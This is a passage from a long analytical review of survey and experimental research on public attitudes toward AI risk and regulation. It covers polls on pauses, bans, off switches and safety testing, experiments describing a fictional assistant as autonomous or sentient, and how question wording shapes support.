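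Familiarity with AI doesn't separate supporters from opponents either. More than 80% of Market Optimists, Hopeful Regulators and Pragmatic Sceptics have used AI tools, but the share who are concerned ranges from 27% to 81% across these groups. Stone's index of AI literacy averages nine ratings of how familiar people say they are with AI and its risks, according to his methods section. It therefore measures confidence at least as much as knowledge, though he presents it as a measure of what people actually understand.

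The *California AI Compass*, an earlier survey of 1,400 Californians by Diffusion, the organisation Stone directs, found a similar pattern in 2025. Support for strong laws was 48% among Market Optimists, 70% among Hopeful Regulators and 81% among Pragmatic Skeptics. But Stone deliberately kept the Californian structure for the British survey, splitting one group in two, so the similarity between the two sets of groups is weaker confirmation than it looks. Groups with the same name can also contain different kinds of people. Britain's Pragmatic Sceptics are mostly middle-class and 82% have used AI, while 69% of California's have no college degree and only 58% have used a popular chatbot.

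### Does fear cause support for restrictions?

Each survey measured fear of AI and support for restrictions at the same time, so the correlation doesn't show which influences the other. The simplest explanation is that fear leads people to want restrictions, but the influence could also run the other way. For example, a man who wants a ban on AGI because he dislikes the billionaires building it may agree in a survey that AI may harm future generations, partly because that would justify the ban.

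The German results show how hard it is to tell whether fear shapes policy views or the reverse. Cremaschi and colleagues say that fear of losing control drives the view that the EU's rules are too weak, but also that this view contributes to the fear. Both could be true, since a powerful technology is more frightening if nobody seems to be in charge of it.

Distrust could also cause both fear and support for restrictions, but it doesn't seem to fully explain the link between them. In Bullock and colleagues' model, which compares people with equal trust in companies, governments and AI, the link between perceived risk and support shrinks only from 0.60 to 0.49 for slowing and from 0.64 to 0.59 for bans. The survey measures trust imperfectly, and better measures might reduce the link further, but they probably wouldn't remove it.

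A trait that the survey didn't measure could still explain the link between perceived risk and support for bans. The t-statistic for perceived risk implies a correlation of about 0.55 between the two among people who are alike on everything else in the model. To account for all of that, the trait would need a correlation of about 0.74 with each (0.74 × 0.74 = 0.55). That is stronger than the correlation between trusting governments and trusting companies in the same survey (0.68), so a trait such as general pessimism is unlikely to be enough.

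A general dislike of AI is a more serious possible explanation, because it could affect a person's answer to every question about AI. In the German data, 56% of people who strongly believed that AI would spread misinformation also strongly feared it would become uncontrollable, compared with 19% of those who strongly rejected the misinformation claim. This may reflect a general dislike, since the two dangers are very different and someone who dislikes AI would be likely to agree with both.

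Fear probably leads some people to support restrictions, but by less than the coefficients suggest, since general dislike and reverse influence would both inflate them. Even at face value, the coefficients imply that a single message would have a modest effect. A text that raised perceived risk by 0.2 standard deviations would raise support for bans by 0.2 × 0.59, or about 0.12 standard deviations, which is a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale.

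Bullock and colleagues say their data can't establish causes, and call for experiments and repeated surveys. An experiment that gave people different descriptions of AI would also test whether the way people picture AI affects how much they fear it, a link that AIMS left out.

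## Experiments that describe an AI as autonomous or sentient

In experiments, Pauketat and colleagues gave people different descriptions of Corion, a fictional AI assistant, then asked them how harmful AI is and whether they supported bans on some advanced forms of it. Calling Corion autonomous made people see AI in general as slightly more harmful but didn't noticeably raise support for the bans. Calling it sentient had inconsistent effects on both.

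The researchers ran three pilot studies with 374 people and four experiments with 2,702, all US adults recruited through Prolific. They published their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for results that look significant. Corion does calculations, solves problems, and finds and summarises information, so it is closer to a chatbot than to AGI. But people may picture AGI as autonomous, sentient or both, and Agüera y Arcas noted that some associate it with consciousness.

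### What people mean by autonomy and sentience

In the first pilot, 124 people defined autonomy and sentience in their own words. They explained autonomy in terms of independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience in terms of feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness.

In the second pilot, 100 people ranked capacities by how well they fitted the words "autonomy" and "sentience". Their idea of autonomy was fairly compact and close to the scholarly one. It centred on making one's own choices and being able to change one's goals, along with self-control, free will and not depending on others. Their idea of sentience was more mixed. They put most weight on feelings, such as pain, pleasure and moods, but also included self-awareness, free will, human-like intelligence and being alive.

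Free will appears in both lists, although a being could feel pain without being able to make choices. Someone who reads that an AI is sentient may therefore also assume that it is clever and makes its own decisions. The pilots were too small and unrepresentative to show how many Americans think this way, but they gave the researchers reason to expect that a text about one trait would also change people's views of the other.

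Pauketat and colleagues point out that most combinations of autonomy and sentience are easy to imagine. A calculator has neither. They class ChatGPT and the Roomba vacuum cleaner as autonomous but not sentient, and the android Data in *Star Trek* as both. A machine that has feelings but can't act on its own is much harder to picture, and some participants later had to picture one.

### The descriptions of Corion

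The researchers tested drafts on another 150 people, then settled on two matched pairs of texts, each text with seven statements and a short story about a cool breeze. In one pair, the autonomous Corion "acts completely independently from others in the world". When the breeze cooled the room, this Corion turned itself on, abandoned its calculations and read about wind and heat. The non-autonomous Corion stayed off until someone needed a new calculation. In the other pair, the sentient Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze and remained content long afterwards, while the non-sentient one felt nothing.

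All participants then read about Corion's day at work. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped. Participants rated Corion's mind, autonomy and sentience from 0 to 100. They also answered questions about AI in general on seven-point scales, including whether they supported a set of bans, how people should treat AI and whether "robots/AIs" may be harmful. The harm questions were almost the same as the AIMS measure of perceived risk, but without the statement about extinction.

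The autonomous Corion is not very menacing. It neglects its work, but only to read about the weather, and nothing in the published examples suggests that it is powerful or that anyone has lost control of it. People might have reacted more strongly to a machine that neglected a power grid in the same way.

### One trait at a time

Experiment 1 tested autonomy alone, on 254 people. The descriptions worked, since people rated the autonomous version of Corion at 75 out of 100 for autonomy on average and the non-autonomous version at 12. Those who read about the autonomous version also saw AI in general as more harmful, by 0.28 standard deviations, or about half a point on the seven-point scale.

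Their support for bans was only 0.12 standard deviations higher, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a decrease of about 0.12 to an increase of about 0.37, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the effect on perceived harm.

Experiment 2 tested sentience alone, on 256 people. Describing Corion as sentient raised perceived harm by 0.32 standard deviations and support for bans by 0.30, both statistically significant. On its own, this looks like good evidence that sentient AI frightens people into wanting restrictions.

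However, people who read that Corion was sentient also rated its autonomy 37 points higher, although the text described only sensing and feeling. In Experiment 1, the autonomy text also raised perceived sentience by 30 points. So the sentient Corion may have worried people because they assumed it could act on its own.

### Both traits at once

To separate the two traits, Pauketat and colleagues told each participant in Experiments 3 and 4 whether Corion was autonomous and whether it was sentient. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the four combinations. Experiment 3 had 741 participants and Experiment 4 had 1,451. Experiment 4 also described the traits without the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", in case participants already understood those words differently.

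The paper reports these two experiments in a different statistic, which converts to roughly the standardised effects below. An asterisk marks effects significant at the 5% level, and ± marks small, non-significant effects whose direction the statistic doesn't show.

| Experiment | People | Autonomy on perceived harm | Autonomy on bans | Sentience on perceived harm | Sentience on bans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
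| 1 | 254 | 0.28* | 0.12 | – | – |
| 2 | 256 | – | – | 0.32* | 0.30* |
| 3 | 741 | 0.24* | ±0.06 | ±0.02 | −0.15* |
| 4 | 1,451 | 0.11* | 0.00 | ±0.06 | ±0.01 |

Describing an AI as autonomous raised perceived harm in all three experiments that tested it. The average effect, weighted by experiment size, was about 0.16, with a margin of error of about 0.08, so the effect is almost certainly real but small. It was smallest in the largest experiment, though differences of this size between experiments could easily arise by chance.

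Describing Corion as sentient no longer raised perceived harm once the texts also stated whether it was autonomous. This fits the idea that people in Experiment 2 were reacting to autonomy they had inferred from the description of sentience. In the later experiments, the sentience text still made Corion seem more autonomous, but by only about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.64 in Experiment 2.

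The idea that people infer autonomy from sentience doesn't explain the results on bans nearly as well. If sentience raised support for bans in Experiment 2 only because people inferred autonomy, describing Corion as autonomous should have raised support too, and it didn't clearly do so. In Experiment 3, sentience lowered support. The two effects of sentience differ by about 0.45 standard deviations, which is hard to attribute to chance.

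Pauketat and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the reversal. Experiment 3 took place after the release of ChatGPT, when the news about AI was very different. Its participants were also told explicitly that sentience and autonomy were separate, which may have contradicted their existing mental models. Experiment 4 removed the labels and found no effect of sentience on support for bans in either direction. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy had no effect on policy support and that sentience had an inconsistent one, which seems right. Averaged over the three experiments that tested it, weighted by size, the effect of sentience on support for bans was about zero.

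The researchers had also expected a Corion with both traits to seem the most threatening, since earlier work had found that people were more afraid of an AI that could both think and feel than of one that could do only one. The evidence for this is weak. In Experiment 3, people who read about the version with both traits perceived more harm than those who read about the version with neither or with sentience alone, but the differences were only just significant. In the larger Experiment 4, no two versions differed significantly.

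Pauketat and colleagues pooled 42 effects from the four experiments in a meta-analysis. Sentience had an average effect of 0.90 standard deviations and autonomy 0.70. These averages are so large because they include participants' ratings of how autonomous and sentient Corion was, which mostly show that participants had read the text. Without those ratings, sentience still had the larger average effect, but the remaining outcomes included how much of a mind Corion seemed to have. Autonomy was the only trait that raised perceived harm every time, so the averages don't show that calling an AI sentient alarms people more than calling it autonomous.

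### Were the experiments large enough to detect an effect on bans?

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found that, in the AIMS data, each standard deviation of perceived risk went with 0.59 standard deviations more support for bans. If autonomy raises perceived harm by 0.28, as in Experiment 1, and the same slope applies, support for bans should rise by about 0.17 standard deviations (0.28 × 0.59).

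Experiment 1 had about 127 people in each group, too few to reliably detect effects smaller than about 0.35. A true effect of 0.17 would be statistically significant only about one time in four. The result for bans is therefore very weak evidence that autonomy has no effect, and the estimate of 0.12 is close to the prediction.

Pooling Experiments 1, 3 and 4 gives a much better test, because 1,228 people read about an autonomous Corion and 1,218 about a non-autonomous one. With groups that large, an effect of 0.17 would be statistically significant about 98% of the time. The pooled estimate is between −0.01 and 0.03, depending on the direction of the small difference in Experiment 3, and its margin of error of about 0.08 rules out an effect of 0.17.

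But pooling the three experiments also lowers the predicted effect on support for bans. Across all three, describing an AI as autonomous raised perceived harm by 0.16 rather than 0.28, so support should rise by only 0.16 × 0.59, or about 0.09. Even with the pooled data, the chance of detecting an effect that small is only about two in three, and it may fall just inside the margin of error. Autonomy could therefore have no effect on support for these bans, or raise it by nearly 0.1.

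### Why support for bans didn't clearly rise

One explanation is that fear of AI has little influence on whether people want to ban it. In every experiment, people who perceived more harm also supported bans more (correlations between 0.45 and 0.58). If fear caused that support, a text that raised fear should have raised support too. But if a general dislike of AI explains both answers, a text could make people slightly more fearful without changing their views on bans. This is consistent with an exploratory analysis of Experiment 4, in which the researchers found some evidence that the autonomy text raised perceived harm by making Corion seem more autonomous, but no similar path to support for bans.

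The link could also be real but weaker than the correlations imply. If the true slope were half of 0.59, describing an AI as autonomous would raise support by about 0.05 standard deviations, and these experiments couldn't distinguish that from zero.

Pauketat and colleagues suggest another explanation, that what one AI is like may matter little for policy on all AI. The effects were indeed much smaller on questions less directly about Corion. In Experiment 1, the autonomy text changed ratings of Corion's own autonomy by 3.2 standard deviations, more than ten times its effect on perceived harm from AI in general. People may sensibly decide that they can't infer much about other AI from one strange assistant. But the harm questions were also about AI in general, and answers to those did change, so this explanation accounts better for the small effect on perceived harm than for the lack of a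 corresponding change in support for bans.

The choice of bans probably explains much of this. The paper quotes only one of the three, a global ban on developing "AI-enhanced humans", but that wording matches a scale from the first AIMS survey, reported in Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2022), *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*. The scale was intended to measure caution about artificial sentience, and it averaged support for that ban with support for bans on sentient AI and on robot-human hybrids. If the Corion experiments used the same three bans, none of them was about autonomous AI, and someone alarmed that Corion ignores its instructions would have no particular reason to want a ban on robot-human hybrids.

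Because one of the bans was on sentient AI, the researchers checked the Experiment 1 results without it and found them similar. This check doesn't solve the problem for autonomy, because the remaining bans, on enhanced humans and hybrids, are even less related to the machine that participants had read about.

An earlier experiment also suggests that a description changes support for a policy only when the policy concerns the kind of machine described. *Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) tested whether perceived autonomy made robots seem more threatening. According to Pauketat and colleagues, people who read that a robot was autonomous saw more threat to human safety, resources and identity. They were also more supportive of halting robotics research, a policy that concerned the kind of machine they had read about. The result may not hold for software, but it shows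 that describing a machine as autonomous can change support for a restriction.

Sympathy for Corion is a less likely explanation. The autonomy text increased moral concern for AI as well as fear of it, and all participants had just read about a boss treating Corion unfairly, so some might have felt too sorry for it to want a ban. But in the 2021 AIMS survey, support for the same three bans didn't correlate with moral consideration of sentient AIs. If sympathy strongly reduced support for these bans, support and moral consideration should have been negatively correlated.

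The poorly matched bans also make general dislike a more plausible explanation. Bans on enhanced humans and hybrids have little to do with most of the harm people fear from AI, yet the scale that seems to include them correlated with perceived harm at around 0.5. Much of that correlation probably reflects a broader wariness of new technology or of AI. The AIMS slope of 0.59 may be inflated in the same way, though its bans fit the fear better because two of the three concern AI smarter than humans. The Corion experiments therefore give some reason to doubt that frightening people about AI makes them want it banned, but they didn't test whether picturing AGI as autonomous makes people want it banned.

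### A direct test for AGI

A direct test would describe AGI, rather than one office assistant, and ask about policies on AGI. All participants could read the same definition, for example that AGI can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. A randomly chosen third would then read that AGI would set its own goals and act without instructions, another third would read that it would act only when a person told it to, and the rest would read nothing about autonomy.

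The Corion experiments had no group like that last one. They compared an AI that acts completely independently with one that can never turn itself on, so it's unclear whether the autonomous version alarmed people or the inert version reassured them. If most people already picture AI as autonomous, describing it that way adds little, and most of the difference comes from the inert version reassuring them. Telling people in a message about AI risk that AGI would act on its own might then change almost nothing.

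AIMS already includes suitable questions about banning AGI smarter than humans, which 63% supported in 2023, and banning data centres large enough to train it, which 64% supported (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024). The researchers should analyse these separately instead of averaging them with other bans. They could also keep the question about banning robot-human hybrids as a comparison. If the autonomy text raised support for banning AGI but not hybrids, people would be responding to the danger described. If it raised both equally, the text would more likely have made them warier of technology in general. Some questions should offer a choice between two policies, to guard against acquiescence.

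The sample would have to be much larger than in the Corion experiments. It would take about 1,570 people in each group, or roughly 4,700 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise support for a ban on AGI from 63% to about 67%.

The sample should also be nationally representative. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares the answers of 1,510 Prolific users and a national sample of 1,099 people to the AIMS questions in late 2024. Among the Prolific users, 57% supported a ban on sentient AI, compared with 66% of the national sample. The Prolific users also perceived less threat from AI. Differences in age, politics, experience with AI and other measured traits explained only about 8% of the gap on the scale measuring support for bans, so researchers can't easily correct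 for the gap by reweighting.

Random assignment makes the comparison between the versions of Corion fair even in an unusual sample, but the same text could affect other people differently. For example, 64% of the Prolific users had talked to a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the national sample. People with that experience may have firmer ideas about what AI can do, so a page of facts about an imaginary AI might affect them less.

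## Support for specific rules, and how far wording moves it

Three national polls from September 2026 show which AI restrictions Americans favour when no one has first tried to change how they picture AI. Most of the questions are about AI in general or "powerful" AI rather than AGI.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of US adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" was supported by 86% and opposed by 9%. When given four options for what US companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that people preferred slowing AI to stopping it.

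In a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

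The most detailed questions about rules come from the AI Policy Institute, a group that advocates AI regulation. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and published every question in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026). The table arranges its results and Quinnipiac's by type of rule:

| Type of rule | Poll | Proposal | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards | Quinnipiac University Poll | Independent safety standards, even if AI slows down | 86% | 9% |
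| Standards | AI Policy Institute | Mandatory safeguards, instead of no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Testing | AI Policy Institute | A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% |
| Testing | AI Policy Institute | Government tests for national security risks | 59% | 23% |
| Off switch | AI Policy Institute | A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI | 86% | 6% |
| Pause | Quinnipiac University Poll | Stop until safety can be evaluated (one of four options) | 30% | – |
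| Ban | AI Policy Institute | Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, instead of no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Ban | AI Policy Institute | The same ban, instead of mandatory safeguards | 21% | 66% |

Question wording, rather than voters' preferences, may explain why the off switch scored higher than tests. The AI Policy Institute asked people whether they agreed that there should be an off switch and gave no argument against it. Its questions about testing included critics' warnings that tests would slow American AI or give the government too much control. In another of the institute's agree-or-disagree questions, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

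Both questions about testing included critics' arguments, yet support differed by 12 points. The gap was widest among Democrats, of whom 56% supported the tests for national security risks and 72% supported the bill. It was 13 points among independents and 7 among Republicans. The question about national security risks began by describing what the federal government was already doing with AI companies. Some Democrats and independents may have been reluctant to endorse the Trump administration's work, which would mean that support for testing depends partly on who does it.

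The AI Policy Institute's report on the survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), presents some of the results more favourably than they deserve. One heading says that every oversight measure tested cleared 65% among Republicans, but the report's own tables show 62% for required government review and 61% for government-led standards. The question on safeguards versus no regulation was also lopsided, because it mentioned that safeguards would prevent bioweapons and keep AI under human control but mentioned no benefits of having no regulation. When the alternative was milder, voluntary government review, respondents favoured required review by 65% to 22%. That is still a large majority, and probably a better guide to support than the 78% to 8% result for safeguards over no regulation.

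### The alternative matters more than the adjectives

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 63% of voters chose a ban when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose the same ban when the alternative was safeguards. At least 42% (63 − 21) must therefore have picked the ban over no regulation but not over safeguards. The institute concludes that most of them were rejecting an unregulated industry, not calling for prohibition, which seems right. Similarly, 57% preferred a local ban on data centres to having them without AI rules, but only 38% preferred the ban to having them with AI rules.

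This helps explain why polls disagree about a pause. Just under two-thirds of the Future of Life Institute's respondents supported a pause when they rated it on its own, but only 30% of Quinnipiac's chose to stop development when they could choose to slow it down instead. Some of the other 70% may have supported a pause too, since people who liked both options had to pick one, and many would pick the milder. But we can't tell from a poll showing majority support for a pause whether people would accept something less.

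Asking about "superintelligence" leaves the same ambiguity. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters that defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. In the survey, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Those opposed may support a permanent ban, or a delay until someone has solved the problem of control.

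### Fear of people using AI

Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. More people said humans (52%) than agents (33%), even though the poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue agents.

An off switch would do little to stop a person from using an obedient AI to design a weapon. About half of the public worries more about this kind of misuse than about loss of control, so rules aimed at loss of control don't address their bigger worry. Still, CBS News found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and someone who fears both dangers can want rules against both.

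But the result makes it risky to treat concern about human survival as concern about losing control. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned about survival and 33% feared agents more than people, so at least 40% were concerned about survival without considering agents the greater danger. Some of them may picture a terrorist with a powerful tool, which would give them good reason to want tests for bioweapons and strong security at AI companies, but less reason to want a ban on autonomous systems.

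The polls can't show whether support for rules divides this way. Respondents to the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred safeguards to both no regulation and a ban, but those safeguards had to prevent AI both from being used to make bioweapons and from evading human control, so a person worried about either danger would have chosen them. A pollster could easily separate the two by describing one danger to half the sample and the other to the rest. If they also asked what people had pictured, they could see whether those who imagine a tool in the wrong hands favour different rules from those who imagine a machine with its own aims.

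The picture that comes to mind may not be a person's main worry. When the Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, about the AP-NORC poll, he brought up *The Terminator*, but his biggest concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

### Two wording tests from 2023

In spring 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, YouGov asked Americans about a pause in three ways. Support was 58%, 61% and 60%. The version with 60% support included a short statement of opposition to the pause, which evidently made little difference.

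Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, tested a more neutral wording on 2,444 US adults for the think tank Rethink Priorities. One of YouGov's versions said that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Elsey and Moss wrote that "some" had, and added that other technology leaders disagreed. They found 51% in favour and 25% against, with the rest neutral or unsure. Their wording may have lowered support by 7 to 10 points, but some of that gap could come from surveying a different sample.

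Samples and methods can matter a lot. Monmouth University found in January 2023 that 55% favoured a federal agency for AI similar to the one that approves drugs, while 41% were opposed. Three months later, Elsey and Moss asked a very similar question and found 70% in favour and 21% opposed. The 15-point gap in support is far larger than the differences between YouGov's three wordings, although news about AI between the two polls could explain part of it.

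AIMS gives a clearer example of how the direction of a question changes the answer, since 71% agreed with regulation that slows AI and 37% agreed with the reversed statement. If both figures are shares of the whole sample, at least 8% of people (71 + 37 − 100) must have agreed with both. The true number could be larger, since some people may have agreed with neither:

| Agreed with both statements | Supported regulation only | Opposed regulation only | Agreed with neither |
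| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 63% | 29% | 0% |
| 15% | 56% | 22% | 7% |
| 25% | 46% | 12% | 17% |

So true support could be anything from a modest majority to a plurality, with acquiescence raising it to 71%. But acquiescence didn't create the lead over opposition. In every row, people who consistently supported regulation outnumber those who consistently opposed it by 34 points, because anyone who agreed with both statements adds equally to the 71% and the 37%.

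AIMS also found majorities for every ban and pause it asked about:

| Proposal in AIMS, 2023 | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Six-month pause on AI development | 69% |
| Ban on AGI smarter than humans | 63% |
| Global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans | 64% |
| Global ban on developing sentience in AI | 70% |
| Global ban on AI-enhanced humans | 71% |
| Global ban on robot-human hybrids | 72% |

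The Sentience Institute suggests that support for the last two might reflect a general sense that advanced AI is risky, and the narrow range of answers fits that. Only 49% of the same sample said AI development was too fast, so at least 22% supported regulation to slow it without thinking it was too fast. Some of them may have wanted to be careful, and others may have agreed with any statement they were shown.

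### Costs, counter-arguments and China

Most of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted AI to slow down anyway, so the phrase "even if it slows down AI development" was a weak test of their support. A harder test would ask whether people still support a rule if it means losing something they want to keep.

In summer 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 US adults a briefing on AI, then five arguments for and five against a proposal to make new AI programs pass a test before use. The proposal covered programs that make important decisions about people, in areas such as healthcare, banking and hiring, rather than AGI. Experts from each side of the debate reviewed the material, according to the study's summary, *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

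The arguments against testing included higher consumer prices, benefits lost to slower innovation, and the risk that bureaucrats would build their own political bias into the tests. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 59% to 69% of respondents found each argument against the proposal convincing, compared with 77% to 84% for each argument in favour. After weighing the arguments, 79% still favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it.

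At least 43% of respondents found both the first argument for testing (83%) and the first argument against it (60%) convincing. This could be acquiescence again, but a reasonable person can also see merit in both sides. People with less education usually acquiesce more, yet final support for testing was 75% among people with no more than a high school education and 93% among those with a postgraduate degree. So acquiescence probably isn't the main reason most respondents supported testing.

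Everyone in the Maryland survey read the arguments, so the survey can't show how much they changed people's minds. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a poll for an advocacy group, offers a rough comparison. It asked, without listing counter-arguments, whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them, and 76% said yes while 12% said no. Support was similar in both surveys, which suggests that hearing the case against testing doesn't reduce support by much, though the two rules differ and opposition was higher in the Maryland survey.

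Rivalry with China doesn't seem to make most Americans want faster AI development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favored developing AI carefully to manage risks, while two in ten favored developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. After mentioning both foreign competitors and national security risks, the AI Policy Institute asked whether the government should focus on helping American companies develop AI quickly or on reviewing advanced models for safety. Respondents chose safety review by 69% to 19%.

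Support was weaker for working with other countries on shared safety standards, with 55% in favour and 26% against. This was the lowest support for any safety measure in the survey. The institute's question included warnings that adversaries like China might continue without restrictions and about foreign influence over US companies. The warning about China may have lowered support, but so may the one about foreign influence, and some people may dislike international rules regardless.

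Rivalry can also be a reason to support restrictions. In the institute's survey, 64% supported limits on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, and 71% said that keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage mattered more than giving developers freedom to innovate. None of these polls presented the China argument to only a random half of respondents, so its effect on support for safety rules remains unmeasured.

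### What kind of regulation, and by whom?

Polls that describe one rule at a time don't show which features of the rule matter. In a December 2025 experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US to choose between pairs of invented proposals. Each person made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

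The purpose of a proposal mattered most. People chose proposals to protect safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals to strengthen innovation. That figure includes the roughly 43% of pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose. When the purposes differed, the results imply that people chose the safety proposal about 61% of the time. This is a clear majority, but much smaller than the 86% who endorse safety standards in a poll, probably because people had to give something up. Some respondents may also have clicked at random, which would pull the figure towards 50%.

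Whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules made only about 3 points of difference on average, and so did whether the rules were national or international. People in China, Germany, the UK and the US preferred governments to firms, while Brazilians slightly preferred firms. People in five of the seven countries preferred international rules, but Chinese respondents preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Respondents rated even the less popular options above the midpoint, so most seem to have preferred some regulation to none.

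In the same study, respondents who considered AI risky or unpredictable favored safety over innovation more strongly. Left-right ideology made no difference to respondents' choices between proposals. As in AIMS, the link with perceived risk is only a correlation.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked about AI much closer to AGI. Its spring 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults covered "the most capable AI systems", meaning those that "rival or exceed human levels of capability". When asked how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor and oversee such systems, 48% of respondents answered 10 out of 10 and 78% answered 6 or higher.

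When the researchers asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI, the most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who picked a specific option, more than half chose either a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could also mean that people distrust every institution on the list or believe nobody should run such systems. Distrust is common, since 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 39% of AP-NORC's respondents trusted neither political party to handle AI well. The question was also about operating AI rather than regulating it, and someone who doesn't want the government to run an AI system might still want it to inspect one.

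People who were more concerned about China were somewhat more likely to choose American institutions. In the study's statistical model, each extra point of concern on the ten-point scale raised the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" by about 14%. Concern about China had no significant effect on choosing a multinational partnership. People who considered oversight more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, by about 23% per point.

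### Are these opinions invented on the spot?

Most people may never have thought about AI regulation and may make up an answer when a pollster calls. Elsey and Moss warn that their own survey questions may produce such "pseudo-opinions", and their results give some grounds for the worry. In April 2023, 51% of people supported a pause on AI research, even though 72% said they worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives and only 4% picked it as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war.

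The usual reply is that different polls find similar results. In 2026, 63% of Americans in Pew's February survey said AI was moving too fast, as did 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) and 64% in AP-NORC's poll. In Quinnipiac University polls, 69% said in April 2025 that the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, and 74% said so in March 2026.

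Consistency between polls is weaker evidence that people hold real opinions than it looks. Suppose 1,000 people with no opinion each roll a die, and say that AI is moving too fast if they get 4 or less. About 67% will say so in every poll. To rule this out, a pollster has to ask the same people twice, because people rolling dice would repeat their first answers only by chance.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center did so in *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026), interviewing 1,241 US adults in February or March and again in June or July. Their two answers about AI's likely impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64, close to the 0.66 for their reports of how often they used AI, so most people weren't making up a new opinion each time. In the first full survey, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and in the second 68% did, but the centre didn't report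 how consistently individuals answered that question. In the second survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little, a gap that wouldn't appear if people were answering at random.

An opinion that someone forms during a survey can still be meaningful. A woman who has never considered an off switch for AI may decide at once that she wants one, for the same reasons she wants one on a chainsaw. She might change her mind after hearing the drawbacks, but the Maryland survey suggests that many people would still support a rule of that general kind.

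People seem much less sure how AI should be regulated than whether the government has done enough. Only 1% of Annenberg's respondents were unsure whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. Opinions on specific measures can also change quickly. In the four months between Annenberg's surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to harm the country barely changed.

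## Cultural mindsets about AI and the messages tested against them

*Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is the result of nearly six years of work by the FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that advises campaigners on communication. The institute identified the assumptions behind people's opinions about AI rules, which pollsters rarely record, and tested messages against them. It calls these assumptions cultural mindsets, meaning ways of thinking that are widely shared in a society and taken for granted.

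The MacArthur Foundation commissioned the work because groups it funds were struggling to show the public how AI can worsen racial and economic inequality, as the institute's chief executive explained in Response-ability.tech's *Nat Kendall-Taylor* (2021). These groups campaign on subjects such as facial recognition. The research covered AI in general and predictive algorithms (programs that use past data to estimate what will happen), not AGI, but people brought up AI taking over the world without being asked.

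### Five obstacles in public thinking

The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating about the Social Implications of AI* (2021) describes how researchers began by interviewing 11 experts and advocates about what the public should understand. In October 2020 they interviewed 25 Americans for about two hours each, first about technology and AI in general and then about AI's use in two of three fields: policing, child welfare and health care. They searched the transcripts for assumptions that people relied on without stating. When someone reasoned in two conflicting ways, the researchers judged which influenced that person's conclusions more. According to the report, the ways of thinking it describes typically appeared in a large majority of interviews.

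Conklin, L’Hôte and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*, grouped the findings into five obstacles:

| Subject | How interviewees tended to think | What the experts wanted them to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What AI is | Any impressive new gadget, such as a Fitbit | Search engines and social media feeds use AI too |
| How algorithms work | Data goes in and answers come out, and prediction is like surveillance or fortune-telling | Algorithms estimate what could happen, often from biased data |
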